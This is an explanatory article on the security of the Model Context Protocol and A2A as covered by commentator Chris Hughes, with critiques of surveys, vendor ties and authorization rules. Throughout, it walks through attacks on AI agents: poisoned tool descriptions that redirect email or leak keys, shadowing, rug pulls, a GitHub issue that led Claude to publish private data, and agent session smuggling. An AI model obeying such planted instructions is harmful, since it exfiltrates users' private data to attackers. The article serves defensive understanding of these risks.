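# Chris Hughes on the security of the Model Context Protocol and of AI agents' connections to tools

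## Chris Hughes's work on agent security, and how MCP and A2A operate

Chris Hughes is a US cybersecurity practitioner who writes the *Resilient Cyber* newsletter and hosts a podcast of the same name. Since the spring of 2025 he has followed the security of AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Much of that work concerns how agents connect to their tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. A second open protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents give tasks to one another.

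Hughes writes for people who run security in companies and government. In his pieces on MCP, he picks out what he thinks matters from what researchers and vendors publish and comments on it. He reports no experiments of his own, so almost any claim about MCP in his newsletter is worth tracing to its original source.

### Career and commercial ties

Hughes worked in older branches of security before AI. Zenity, his current employer, credits him with roughly 20 years in cybersecurity and IT, as chief executive, co-founder, chief information security officer and engineer. He was also a Cyber Innovation Fellow at CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. There he worked on software supply chain security, which deals with the risks a program inherits from the outside code its developers build into it. He wrote *Software Transparency* with Tony Turner and *Effective Vulnerability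 Management* with Nikki Robinson. Both subjects apply to MCP. Hughes often compares installing an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an AI application, to using an open-source library, because in both cases a company brings in code written by outsiders.

Hughes wrote *Securing AI Agents* with Ken Huang, and Springer published it in 2025. He later cited the book for the argument that marketplaces of add-on "skills" for agents are a supply chain problem. By March 2026 he was writing another book, *Secure Vibe Coding*, about software made by prompting a model. He said in issue #82 of Resilient Cyber (2026) that he also sat on the review board for the Agentic Top 10, a list of leading risks in agent systems from the software security nonprofit OWASP.

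Hughes has also worked for companies that sell into the market he covers. When he presented an interview with the founder of Endor Labs in April 2025, he disclosed that he was the company's Chief Security Advisor. Endor Labs sells tools for securing the code that developers write and import. He had left by March 2026, when he recommended a new product from "my former colleagues" in issue #87 of Resilient Cyber (2026). The product connects to coding agents through MCP.

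Hughes is now Vice President of Security Strategy at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity's biography of him gives no start date, but he probably had ties to the company by 5 February 2026, when his newsletter included a headline, "Securing AI Where it Acts", that matches the title of a post he wrote for Zenity's site. He had praised the company's research in November 2025 and recommended two of its articles in early January 2026. Neither issue mentions a job there, and he may not have had one yet.

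The newsletter also has paid sponsors. Issue #43 carried an advertisement for Cortex Cloud, a Palo Alto Networks product, and also praised an incident analysis by Unit 42, the company's research group. Issue #72 advertised DeleteMe, a privacy service, with a discount code in the newsletter's name. These ties matter most when Hughes recommends a kind of product, and much less when he relays a report of an attack that other people can reproduce.

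### His writing on MCP since April 2025

Hughes headlined issue #41 of Resilient Cyber, dated 1 April 2025, "MCP Wins the Agent Tooling Wars". He took the verdict from a podcast, *Why MCP Won the Agent Tooling Wars*, in which Nathaniel Whittemore argued that OpenAI's decision to adopt its competitor's protocol had settled the matter. The issue also included Omar Santos's overview of MCP's security architecture and a piece by Maya Kaczorowski. She argued that MCP suits security tools because security products are fragmented, many security staff do not write code, and the field has more data than it can handle. Hughes agreed with Kaczorowski and highlighted her warning that companies would now have to secure their MCP servers and their agents' identities.

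Most of what followed took the same form. Later in April, issue #43 covered MCP at much greater length. It included articles by Christian Posta on authorization, Alex Rosenzweig on how the payments company Block builds on MCP, the cloud security firm Wiz, and Caleb Sima, as well as a paper by Idan Habler and Vineeth Sai Narajala. Hughes described himself as learning "from people far smarter than myself". He added that rapid adoption without attention to security is a recipe for disaster, as earlier technologies had shown.

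In May, Hughes interviewed Narajala, who co-led OWASP's work on securing agent applications and had worked on a public catalogue of MCP's weaknesses and their remedies. In his summary in issue #48 of Resilient Cyber, on 22 May, Hughes called MCP a double-edged sword, a view he has kept since. The protocol exposes companies to new risks, but it also lets security vendors put their checks inside the tools developers work in.

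Through the rest of 2025, MCP appeared in his headlines every month or two, including an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server in May, a "security layer" for MCP in July, and the monitoring of MCP traffic in August. In autumn, issue #67 of Resilient Cyber noted "the growth of MCP malware". Issue #72, in November, covered a 16-page OWASP guide to using third-party MCP servers, a Unit 42 study of an attack on A2A, and figures from a new Endor Labs report.

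That report led Hughes to write the closest thing he has to a stand-alone article on MCP. The article, in Resilient Cyber (2025), is a commentary on Plate and Compagna (2025), in *State of Dependency Management 2025*, and its later sections deal with MCP servers. Endor's researchers had analyzed 10,663 code repositories that implement such servers. The article's main security thesis, that MCP amplifies known kinds of attack and creates no new ones, also comes from those researchers, and Hughes reports it with approval. The article does not clearly separate his words from the report's. One passage repeats the opening of the report's executive summary word for word, and the "we" who analyzed the repositories are Endor's staff. Hughes mentions a recent blog post he did with Endor Labs but not the advisory role he had disclosed in April.

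In January 2026, issue #78 of Resilient Cyber (2026) relayed a survey of MCP in large companies by the vendor Clutch Security. In March, issue #87 covered an academic threat model of four agent protocols, including MCP and A2A. Hughes then turned to the larger question of who an agent is and what it may do, with MCP as one part of it. Headlines that spring concerned "OAuth Challenges for Agentic AI" and "The Unsolved Problem of Agentic IAM" (identity and access management), and none of the long articles he published between mid-May and early July 2026 has MCP in its title.

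### One request through MCP

The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* describes MCP as a standard interface through which models and agents call tools, reach data sources and apply reusable prompts. Tools matter most for security because they can change things in the world. Each connection links an MCP client, which is part of the AI application, to an MCP server, which offers the tools and may run on the user's machine or remotely.

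Suppose a company gives its staff a chat assistant built on a language model. The IT department connects it to two MCP servers. The company runs the first, which gives access to employees' email. An outside developer wrote the second, a free currency converter. An employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest quote, which is in euros, and to reply with the amount in dollars.

The application first connects to each server, and the client asks each one what tools it has, with a request named `tools/list`. The email server answers with three: search, read and send. The converter answers with one. In shortened form, its entry looks like this:

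```
name:         convert_currency
description:  Converts an amount of money from one
              currency to another at today's rate.
inputs:       amount, from, to
```

The middle line is the tool description, text from the server that explains what a tool does and how to call it. The application puts all four entries and the employee's request into the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its answer.

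The model now requests a call by writing out, in a fixed format, the name of a tool and the values to fill in. It has no direct connection to any server. Here it starts with the email search. The client takes that text, asks the employee for approval if the application requires it, and sends the call to the email server. The server runs the search and returns the result, which the application adds to the context. Now that the context includes the quote, the model requests `convert_currency` with 4,000, EUR and USD. The client sends that call to the converter, which returns a dollar figure the same way. Finally, a call to the email server's send tool delivers the reply.

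The two servers never communicate with each other, and the converter receives only what the model puts into a call, in this case a number and two currency codes. The model has to rely on the outside developer's description of the converter, because the converter's code never enters the context. That description sits in the context beside the email tools and the supplier's message, so text from one server can influence what the model does with another. Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding instructions in a tool's description.

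The connecting step changed in 2026. Before then, a client and server began with a handshake and kept a session open, each holding a record of the conversation. *MCP is now stateless* (Copes, 2026) explains that the version of the standard dated 28 July 2026 removes the handshake and the session. Every request now carries all the information the server needs, so any of several identical machines can answer it, and companies can run remote servers more easily. A server can also tell the client how long it may keep a copy of the tool list, a feature that Effloow Lab (2026) reproduced in a small local test. Hughes wrote all the pieces described above before this version was final. The order of events in the office example is the same under both versions.

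### How A2A fits beside it

A2A lets one agent delegate a whole task to another. Say the employee now wants to visit the supplier. The office assistant acts as the client agent and asks a travel agency's agent, the remote agent, to book a train under a certain price. The assistant can check beforehand what the remote agent offers by reading the agency's published description. The remote agent then works with its own model and tools. It may ask about departure times, and the task stays open until it returns an itinerary. The assistant sees the messages and the result, but not how the remote agent reached that result.

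Hughes explained how the two protocols relate in issue #43 of Resilient Cyber, within days of Google's announcement. He wrote that A2A works between agents, letting them collaborate securely, manage tasks and their state, discover what other agents can do, and agree on how to present results to the user. MCP connects an agent to data, tools and services. In the example, the travel agency's agent might well reach its booking system through its own MCP server, so a single errand would use both protocols.

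Hughes took this account, with credit, from a diagram and an article by the AI writer Aurimas Griciūnas. His only comment was that it would be interesting to see how security dealt with the added complexity. Griciūnas had also asked whether A2A might absorb MCP in the long run, a question Hughes repeated without answering. The question is fair, because a developer can wrap a whole agent as a single tool on an MCP server, and the border between the protocols is partly a convention. So far the convention has held, and MCP has kept growing.

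### Adoption and stewardship

Neither protocol now belongs to the company that created it. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, in June 2025, and TinyFish counts more than 150 organizations supporting the version released that July. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. In February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation appointed David Nalley to chair its board and admitted 97 members, including JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By October, it had ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

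At the time of the donation, the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog put monthly downloads at close to half a billion. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a more conservative figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year.

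Download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. A speaker quoted by the Agentic AI Foundation estimated that only about 2% of the connections clients start lead to a tool call. Use is also uneven. In the Endor Labs sample, 66% of servers had fewer than ten GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and organizations such as GitHub, Microsoft and Figma ran 12 of the 20 most popular servers.

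In January, Hughes passed on a Clutch Security survey of companies with at least 10,000 employees. According to his summary, MCP grew by 2,200% in 13 months, which he calls "insane", 15% of "enterprise users" ran at least one server on their own machine, and the survey found 3,000 installations in all. The last two figures are hard to reconcile. If "users" means all employees, 15% of a 10,000-person company is 1,500 people, so two such companies would account for every installation. Hughes does not say whether the term means a narrower group. More important for security, 86% of developers chose to run MCP servers locally even where alternatives existed. Clutch found that the usual monitoring software detects little of what an MCP server does on a developer's own machine.

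## Poisoned tool descriptions and malicious servers

Suppose the developer of the office assistant's currency converter adds a few sentences to its tool description, claiming that, for technical reasons, all outgoing email must go to a certain address, which is the developer's own. The employee makes the same request as before, and everything works normally until the model fills in the recipient for the email tool. It then follows the added sentences and sends the reply to the developer. The employee had approved both tools, the email server worked correctly, and the converter's code may be harmless.

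In tool poisoning, an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. An instruction does not look odd there, and the model has no dependable way to tell whether an employee's request or the tool developer's text carries authority.

### The original experiments

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named the attack in *MCP Security Notification*, which their company, Invariant Labs, published on 1 April 2025. Invariant Labs sells security tools for agents. Hughes ran his headline about MCP winning the tooling wars the same day.

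They first connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's machine and pass their contents in a spare input field. One file typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor followed the instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

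In the second experiment, which closely resembles the office example, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server that offered another adding tool. The adding tool's description changed how the model used the email tool, so Cursor sent every message to the attacker even when the user had named someone else. Invariant calls this shadowing. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool for the attack to work, so a log of tool calls may show only trusted tools.

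Invariant also described the rug pull. Some clients ask the user to approve a tool at installation, but the server can change the description afterwards. The converter could work normally for months, gain users, and then start sending the poisoned text. Invariant compared this to attacks on Python's public package index in which someone uploads a package and later adds harmful code.

Hughes came to these ideas mainly through Narajala and Habler (2025), *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which he recommended in issue #43 of Resilient Cyber as a short guide to how attackers exploit MCP and how to secure it. The paper sorts 21 threats by the part of the system they affect. The longest list covers servers and includes break-ins, impostor servers and poor logging. Shorter lists cover clients, the host application, data sources, tools and prompts. Tool poisoning comes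 under tools, and the paper separately covers attackers who take over the channel that delivers a server's updates. Narajala and Habler ranked the risks by judgment and ran no attacks, so the paper is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how likely each threat is. Hughes's own article on OWASP's *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, which he described in the same issue, covers weaknesses in MCP among other topics, including agent identities and threat modeling.

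Hughes has been inconsistent about whether these attacks are new. In issue #72 of Resilient Cyber, he credited Habler and Narajala with raising "novel attack vectors". His later article on the Endor Labs report endorsed the view that MCP only amplifies known attacks. That view is closer to the position of Invariant, which classifies tool poisoning as a specialized form of indirect prompt injection, meaning injection through material the model reads while it works.

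### How often poisoning succeeds

Invariant showed that the attack was possible, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it works. The study covered 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools and used 1,348 test cases. Each case paired an ordinary request with one poisoned tool description, placed beside the genuine ones in the model's instructions. In some cases the user asked for the poisoned tool itself. In others, the description either presented the tool as a background check that applied whenever the user did something else, such as creating a file, or altered an input to a genuine tool, as in the redirected email.

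The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the model requested a genuine tool to do the harm. They counted a call to the poisoned tool as a failure, so the results understate how often the poisoned description influenced the model. However, they recorded only which calls the model requested, not whether any data left a machine.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Attack texts borrowed from older prompt injection tests almost never worked when the researchers pasted them into tool descriptions, because they contained a command but no reason or occasion to carry it out. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to exploit because they follow instructions better.

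That last finding has not held up well. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related protocol for agents that work in a web browser, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. Five of the test conditions relied on misleading descriptions. The attacker's average success rate was lower against the newer models in three of these conditions and unchanged in two. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attacks never succeeded in three of the five, but they succeeded 38% and 50% of the time in the other two. Two further attacks exploited the way tools register with the browser instead of relying on persuasion. They succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against the newer models, so better models will not fix that weakness.

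*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), published in November, is the broadest measurement so far. It ran 45 attack scenarios on every combination of 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and it let the tools run. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the successes varied widely in seriousness. In 64.9% of them, the evidence of success was a call to the attacker's tool. In another 23.0% the agent contacted the attacker's machine, and in 12.1% the researchers confirmed that a secret had reached it. Confirmed theft occurred in fewer than 3% of all runs. That rate is still serious, because an attacker can publish one description and reach every user who installs the server.

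*Weighing the Envelope* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the choice of model makes a significant difference to the outcome but the choice of framework does not. This may be because none of the 12 frameworks contained an intentional defense against tool poisoning.

### Malicious servers, buggy servers and hostile data

In 2025 Hughes covered several MCP incidents that sound alike in headlines but have different causes. In one, the server was malicious. In September the security company Koi reported on `postmark-mcp`, a package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its author had copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked properly, but the next, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every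 email to the author's server.

This was a rug pull without tool poisoning. The change was in the program, not its description, so the model had nothing suspicious to read and a review of tool descriptions would have found nothing. In the office example, the malicious code would be in the email server, not the converter. The author later deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

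The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that the theft affected about 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It presents these numbers as a rough guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

Hughes reported this case in issue #67 of Resilient Cyber, along with a second server Koi had found, which gave its author remote control of the user's machine as soon as someone installed it. He repeated his comparison with careless use of open-source code. The comparison fits both cases well, because the harm came from running a stranger's program, and a malicious package with no connection to AI could have done the same.

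The flaws in three official Claude Desktop extensions were honest mistakes. Anthropic wrote the extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation, to connect Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Koi found that they inserted text such as a web address into a system command without checking it. An attacker could put a specially built address on a web page. If Claude read the page while answering a question and passed the address to the Chrome extension, the attacker's command would run on the user's computer. Koi reported the problem on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic released full fixes on 28 August.

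Hughes covered the flaws in issue #72 of Resilient Cyber and noted that Anthropic had fixed them. He says they "were rated critical", but Koi gives a score of 8.9, which is "high", just below critical. He also concludes that leading providers can expose customers to "malicious extensions", but these were legitimate extensions with a bug. Even after the fix, a larger exposure remained because the extensions still ran with the user's full permissions. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* later reported LayerX Security's finding that a calendar event could trigger a similar takeover, and described the problem as apparently unresolved.

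The GitHub attack that Hughes put in a headline in May 2025 used a server that was neither malicious nor buggy. GitHub hosts software projects, and anyone can file a problem report, called an issue, on a public one. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner planted instructions in such an issue. They asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look through the project's open issues. The model read the planted text, opened the project owner's private projects and published details from them in the public one, including a salary and plans to move abroad. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers point out that many users switch to "Always Allow".

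Invariant Labs stresses that GitHub could not solve this by repairing its server, because the server had correctly delivered what was on the site. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Simon Willison's commentary on the case, describes a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The office assistant has all three once it can read and send email, even without the converter.

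Checking who publishes a server can keep out malicious servers, and updates fix buggy ones, but neither helps when a sound server delivers a hostile message.

### What the surveys count

Hughes also relies on two vendor surveys to show how exposed companies are. One is Clutch Security's survey of large companies, which he cites in issue #78 of Resilient Cyber (2026). In his wording, 86% of developers run servers locally, so the figure is not a share of servers or of companies. He adds that 95% of "these uses" are on developers' own machines, but does not make clear what the 95% is a share of. Local servers are a worry because they may run with the developer's own access to files and passwords while the security team has no record of them, not because running locally is unsafe in itself.

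Hughes writes that companies had exposed 115 distinct services through MCP, "3% of which contain hardcoded credentials", meaning passwords or keys written directly into the code. Taken literally, that is only three or four services. If Clutch meant 3% of the 3,000 server installations it found, the number would be about 90.

Hughes reports in issue #72 of Resilient Cyber that individuals built 75% of the MCP servers in Endor Labs' data, and that 41% had no license information. The data counts each code repository once, however many people use it. Since organizations run most of the 20 most popular servers, individuals' projects probably account for well below 75% of MCP use.

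He also reports that 82% of servers "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls". An API here is a ready-made function that a program can call. Sensitive ones, such as functions that open files or run commands, can do damage if an attacker controls their input. Servers often need these functions to do their job; a server that manages files, for example, has to open them. A vulnerability exists only if outside input can reach the function without adequate checks. The Claude extensions were vulnerable because they passed unchecked text to a function that could run system commands. They still run system commands after the fix, so a count like Endor's could well still include them.

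The 82% therefore measures how much code needs careful review, and the number of exploitable servers could be far smaller. Hughes words this fairly, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a failure rate. In issue #72, he praises the report without mentioning his advisory role at Endor.

### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026, criticism shifted from individual servers to the protocol itself. When an MCP server runs on the user's machine, the client normally starts it by running a command named in a configuration entry. The two programs then exchange messages through STDIO (standard input and output). In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security objects that Anthropic's official development kits will run whatever command the entry contains. Anyone who can change the entry can therefore run programs on that machine.

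The company ran commands on six live commercial platforms and reported flaws in about ten products, including LiteLLM and the code editor Windsurf. In Windsurf, a prompt injection could trigger the attack without a click from the user. The researchers also got a harmless test version of a malicious server into 9 of 11 MCP directories.

Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports that OX Security raised the matter with Anthropic several times from November 2025, and that Anthropic called the behavior "expected". OX says Anthropic considers the STDIO design a secure default and developers responsible for checking what goes into it.

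Anthropic is right that this feature is meant to start programs, and a person who types a command into their own configuration has not been attacked. The danger arises when a product lets outsiders write that command, for instance through an unprotected web page, and OX itself advises treating such input as untrusted. The 150 million downloads in OX's headline are therefore not a count of vulnerable systems, and "up to 200,000" servers is an upper limit.

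OX has a good argument too. When many separate teams make the same mistake with the same kit, the kit is probably too easy to misuse, and a safer default would protect developers who never think about the problem. But OX overstates its remedy when it says that a list of permitted commands in the official kits would instantly protect every product built on them. OX itself found that attackers could get around such a list in one product, Upsonic, by giving a permitted command harmful arguments.

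Hughes took OX's side in issue #94 of Resilient Cyber, dated 24 April. He called the research "devastating" and the situation "the supply chain nightmare I have been warning about". He said MCP is repeating every structural weakness of npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, with the added danger of direct access to AI agents. The nine directories that accepted a test package support his comparison. It is less useful for settling the STDIO question, which is about how a product handles its configuration. Hughes does not mention Anthropic's reply.

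### Is prompt injection the real fault?

In issue #78 of Resilient Cyber, Hughes endorses a more general argument by the security researcher Joseph Thacker, who holds that prompt injection is usually the delivery route for an attack and rarely the vulnerability itself. The fault usually lies in what the application allows the model to do once the attack arrives. In Thacker's examples, data leaks through an email reply written by the AI, a request to a web page, or an image that the application loads automatically from an address containing the stolen data. In each case, tighter limits on the AI or a human check could have prevented or reduced the harm. Hughes adds that such limits reduce functionality, and that functionality almost always takes priority over security.

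The argument holds up well in the office example. If the assistant may reply only to people already in the email thread, the poisoned description can still deceive the model, but the email tool will reject the developer's address. The same approach works for GitHub, for which Invariant Labs proposed a rule restricting an agent to one project per session. The low refusal rates in *MCPTox* also support Thacker's argument, because they mean a company cannot count on the model to recognize an attack. Simon Willison had similarly warned in April 2025 against combining tools that act for the user with text from untrusted sources.

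Human checks are weaker than limits built into the software. In Invariant's first experiment, the user had a chance to approve the call but could not see the stolen key. Permissions also have gaps. A strict rule about recipients will block legitimate work when staff need to write to a new supplier. A poisoned description could also make the model misstate the price in a reply to the correct supplier without breaking any rule about recipients. The Postmark case involved no injection to contain, and the server needed permission to send email to be useful.

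Companies also have more control over tool poisoning than over the attacks in Thacker's examples, because they can decide which tool descriptions their assistants load and check whether a description has changed since someone approved it. They cannot stop strangers from sending them email or filing issues on a public project, so in those cases they have to limit what the agent can do afterwards. According to Invariant Labs, the basic flaw was that MCP applications trusted tool descriptions without enough checking. Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the damage from a poisoned description but does not fix that flaw.

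## Authentication, authorization and trust between agents

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. In issue #43 of Resilient Cyber, Hughes approached both through two questions from an article by Alex Rosenzweig, a security engineer at Block: how the agent talks to the MCP server, and how the MCP server acts as a client of the system it connects to.

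In the office example, the first question concerns the link between the assistant and the company's email server, and the second concerns the link between that server and the mail service that stores the messages. Each link needs its own credentials and checks, and a company can secure one but not the other. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, Rosenzweig, Virulkar and colleagues (2025) treat the agent as an unpredictable client that may call any tool it can reach, because nobody knows what prompts it will receive. They treat the MCP server as ordinary client software for the service behind it. They point out that MCP doesn't let an agent do anything its user couldn't do, but the agent may take actions the user wouldn't choose. They expect more trouble when a company builds a service for one known program, such as its own mobile app, and later opens it to agents.

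The article also distinguishes between the identities of the person, the agent, and the device or location the agent runs from. If the mail service logs only the employee's name, an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the assistant sent a message, or whether the assistant was running on an office laptop or an intruder's machine. Hughes repeats the questions and this distinction with approval but adds no analysis of his own.

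### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth lets a user grant a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a grant through the July 2026 version of MCP. For the email server, it would go like this:

1. The client sends the email server a request with no credentials. The server refuses and points the client to a document naming its authorization server, the service that signs users in and issues tokens. Here that is the company's usual login system.
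2. The client looks up how to reach the authorization server and identifies itself. Under the newest method its identifier is a web address, where the authorization server finds a description of the application.
3. The client opens a login page for the employee. It asks for a scope, meaning a named set of permissions (here, reading email), and names the email server as the token's intended recipient. The employee signs in and consents.
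4. The authorization server returns a single-use code. The client checks that the code came from the right authorization server and exchanges it for a short-lived access token. It must also produce a secret that it generated before the login, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every call. Each time, the email server checks that an authorization server it trusts issued the token, that the token names this email server as its recipient, and that the scope covers the call.
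6. When the assistant first tries to send a message, the server refuses and names the missing permission. The client makes a new request for it, and the employee may have to consent again.

The model never needs to see the token. Willison (2025) quotes the software engineer Kenton Varda, who argues that the client, the program around the model, should hold the token and never reveal it to the model. With this design, an attacker who poisons a tool description cannot extract the token from the model, but can still get the model to request a call, and the client will attach the token to it.

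Dissanayaka also points out that the employee consents once, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls the employee never anticipated. The server can verify that the grant is valid, but not whether the employee would have wanted a particular call.

### Three ways a grant fails

The simplest failure is a scope that is too broad. In issue #94 of Resilient Cyber, Hughes described a breach at the web hosting company Vercel. Malware infected the computer of an employee at another company, Context AI, and the attacker obtained an OAuth token. A Vercel employee had given an AI office suite "Allow All" permissions, so the token gave the attacker access to Vercel's Google Workspace, and from there to secrets in Vercel's own systems. Anyone who holds a stolen token can use it, but a narrower grant would have given the attacker less access.

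Servers can also expose tokens by forwarding them. If the email server sends the employee's token to an outside search service it relies on, that service, or anyone who breaks into it, can present the token to the email server and read the employee's mail. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough, and requires the email server to obtain its own credential for the search service. Under the recipient check, the email server must also reject a token issued for the currency converter if the converter's developer tries to use it there.

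In the third failure, someone gets a server to use authority that they lack themselves, without stealing a token. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy. Suppose the company gave the email server one credential that opens every mailbox, because that was easier than arranging one per employee. An employee's assistant requests the finance director's inbox, and the server fetches it without checking whether the employee is allowed to read it.

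In January 2026, issue #82 of Resilient Cyber relayed a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection is a problem of this kind, with the language model as the deputy. The GitHub attack fits this description because the model acted on a stranger's text with the project owner's access. The rules on token recipients and passthrough could not have prevented it, because the client sent a valid token to the correct server.

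### MCP's authorization rules since 2024

MCP's first version had no authorization rules. The second, in March 2025, added OAuth and had the MCP server issue tokens as well as accept them. The email server would send the employee to the company's login system, collect a token there, and issue a second token to the client. Rosenzweig and colleagues considered this consistent with existing practice, but warned that if each server's developers had to implement OAuth themselves, some would get it wrong and others would be slow to adopt improvements.

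Others were harsher. Hughes recommended, as a "masterclass" on the subject, a piece by Christian Posta, who writes about MCP for the software company Solo.io. Hughes does not give the title, but it was probably *The MCP Authorization Spec Is…A Mess for Enterprises*, which Posta later cited as his early criticism. That month, Parecki (2025), a specialist in identity standards, showed how to split the MCP server's two jobs between separate services. OAuth had allowed that split for over a decade, and companies could already buy authorization servers or use open-source ones.

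The next version made the split, and each one since has tightened the rules:

| Version of MCP | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| 26 March 2025 | Adds OAuth; the MCP server issues its own tokens |
| 18 June 2025 | A separate authorization server issues tokens; clients can find it automatically; each token names its recipient |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves by a web address; the secret protecting the single-use code becomes mandatory; an extension lets a company's login system grant access centrally |
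| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server answered; a client's registration is valid only with the authorization server that issued it; clearer rules for renewing tokens and adding permissions |

The June 2025 version met the main objection, since MCP servers were "no longer responsible for issuing access tokens" (Parecki, 2025). In *Part Two* of a later tutorial, Posta agreed that the revisions had corrected much of what he had criticized. But *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, a post on his company's blog, found serious obstacles in the June version, though it expected later versions to come closer to its recommendations.

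In November, Parecki (2025) welcomed the extension for companies, which lets the assistant get its token directly from the company's login system. Employees no longer go through a login page for each server, so the IT department decides what the assistant can access. By July 2026, Parecki (2026) had reported a beta program involving Claude and the identity company Okta. Descope, which sells login software, says the July changes formalize what mature authorization servers already did.

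The current specification has separate roles, tokens with a named recipient, and a way for companies to manage access centrally. It does not fully cover Rosenzweig's three identities. The OAuth flow authenticates the employee and identifies the application, but as Dissanayaka notes, a web address does not prove which copy of an agent is calling. No step establishes which device the agent runs on.

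Much still depends on the people who build and run servers. Authorization remains optional in MCP, although *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, a guide to a third-party library, strongly recommends it for servers that handle email. The OAuth rules are for remote servers, while a server on the user's own machine can take its credentials from that machine, so the improvements in the table may change very little for the many developers who run servers locally. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* says the July version leaves agent identity, checks on individual requests, delegation and audit records to companies. Tigera sells security software, but the gaps are real. For example, a token for sending email is equally valid for a message to the supplier and a message to a competitor.

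Under one of the July changes, when the assistant needs a new permission, its client requests the old permissions together with the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a help for long-running tasks, and it does prevent a task from failing halfway through. The drawback is that the assistant's access tends to grow during a task unless someone removes permissions.

Hughes's main point about MCP in Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem*, published in the spring of 2026, is that practice falls short of the rules. He writes that many servers have no proper authentication and that developers often misconfigure OAuth, citing Clutch Security's survey. In March 2026, Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare*, a review sponsored by the access-control company Teleport, had similarly called enterprise authentication and authorization for MCP "a Work in Progress". Hughes wrongly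 credits the June 2025 version of the MCP specification with introducing OAuth, which had arrived in March 2025.

### A2A's authentication

In April 2025, Hughes had thought A2A was ahead of MCP. Summarizing Griciūnas's article in issue #43, he wrote that one of A2A's biggest appeals was parity with "OpenAI's authentication schemes", which gave it robust authentication and authorization, where MCP had drawn criticism. "OpenAI" is almost certainly a slip for OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services, including how callers must authenticate. The slip could make a reader think A2A had borrowed a security system from the company behind ChatGPT.

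Parity with OpenAPI means that an agent can list which familiar authentication method it accepts, such as OAuth or a simple key, in its Agent Card, a file that also describes what the agent can do. The format makes agents easier to connect, but A2A left each operator to decide whether to choose a strong method and check credentials properly. MCP had prescribed a particular arrangement, which gave critics something specific to fault. Hughes's contrast between the two was therefore weaker than it sounded even in April 2025, and MCP's rules have been revised three times since.

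### Agent session smuggling

Later that year, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which strong authentication would not prevent. Hughes summarized the work in issue #72 of Resilient Cyber. The attacker controls a remote agent that another agent has asked for help. A2A lets the two agents exchange several messages during a task and remember earlier ones. Between the original request and the final answer, the malicious agent slips in extra instructions. According to Hughes's summary, these can corrupt the client agent's context, extract data from it, or make it use its tools without authorization.

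In the train booking example, the travel agency's agent first asks the office assistant what time the employee wants to leave, which is a normal question. Its next message says the agency needs the supplier's recent emails to confirm the purpose of the trip. If the assistant complies, it searches the employee's mail and sends those emails. The agency's agent then returns a good itinerary, so an employee who sees only the result has no reason to suspect anything.

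The attack works even if the assistant authenticates the agency's agent at every step. Authentication, even with a signature on each message, shows only that the agency's agent sent the messages, including the smuggled instruction. The agency could still be dishonest, someone could have broken into its systems, or its agent could have read a malicious web page.

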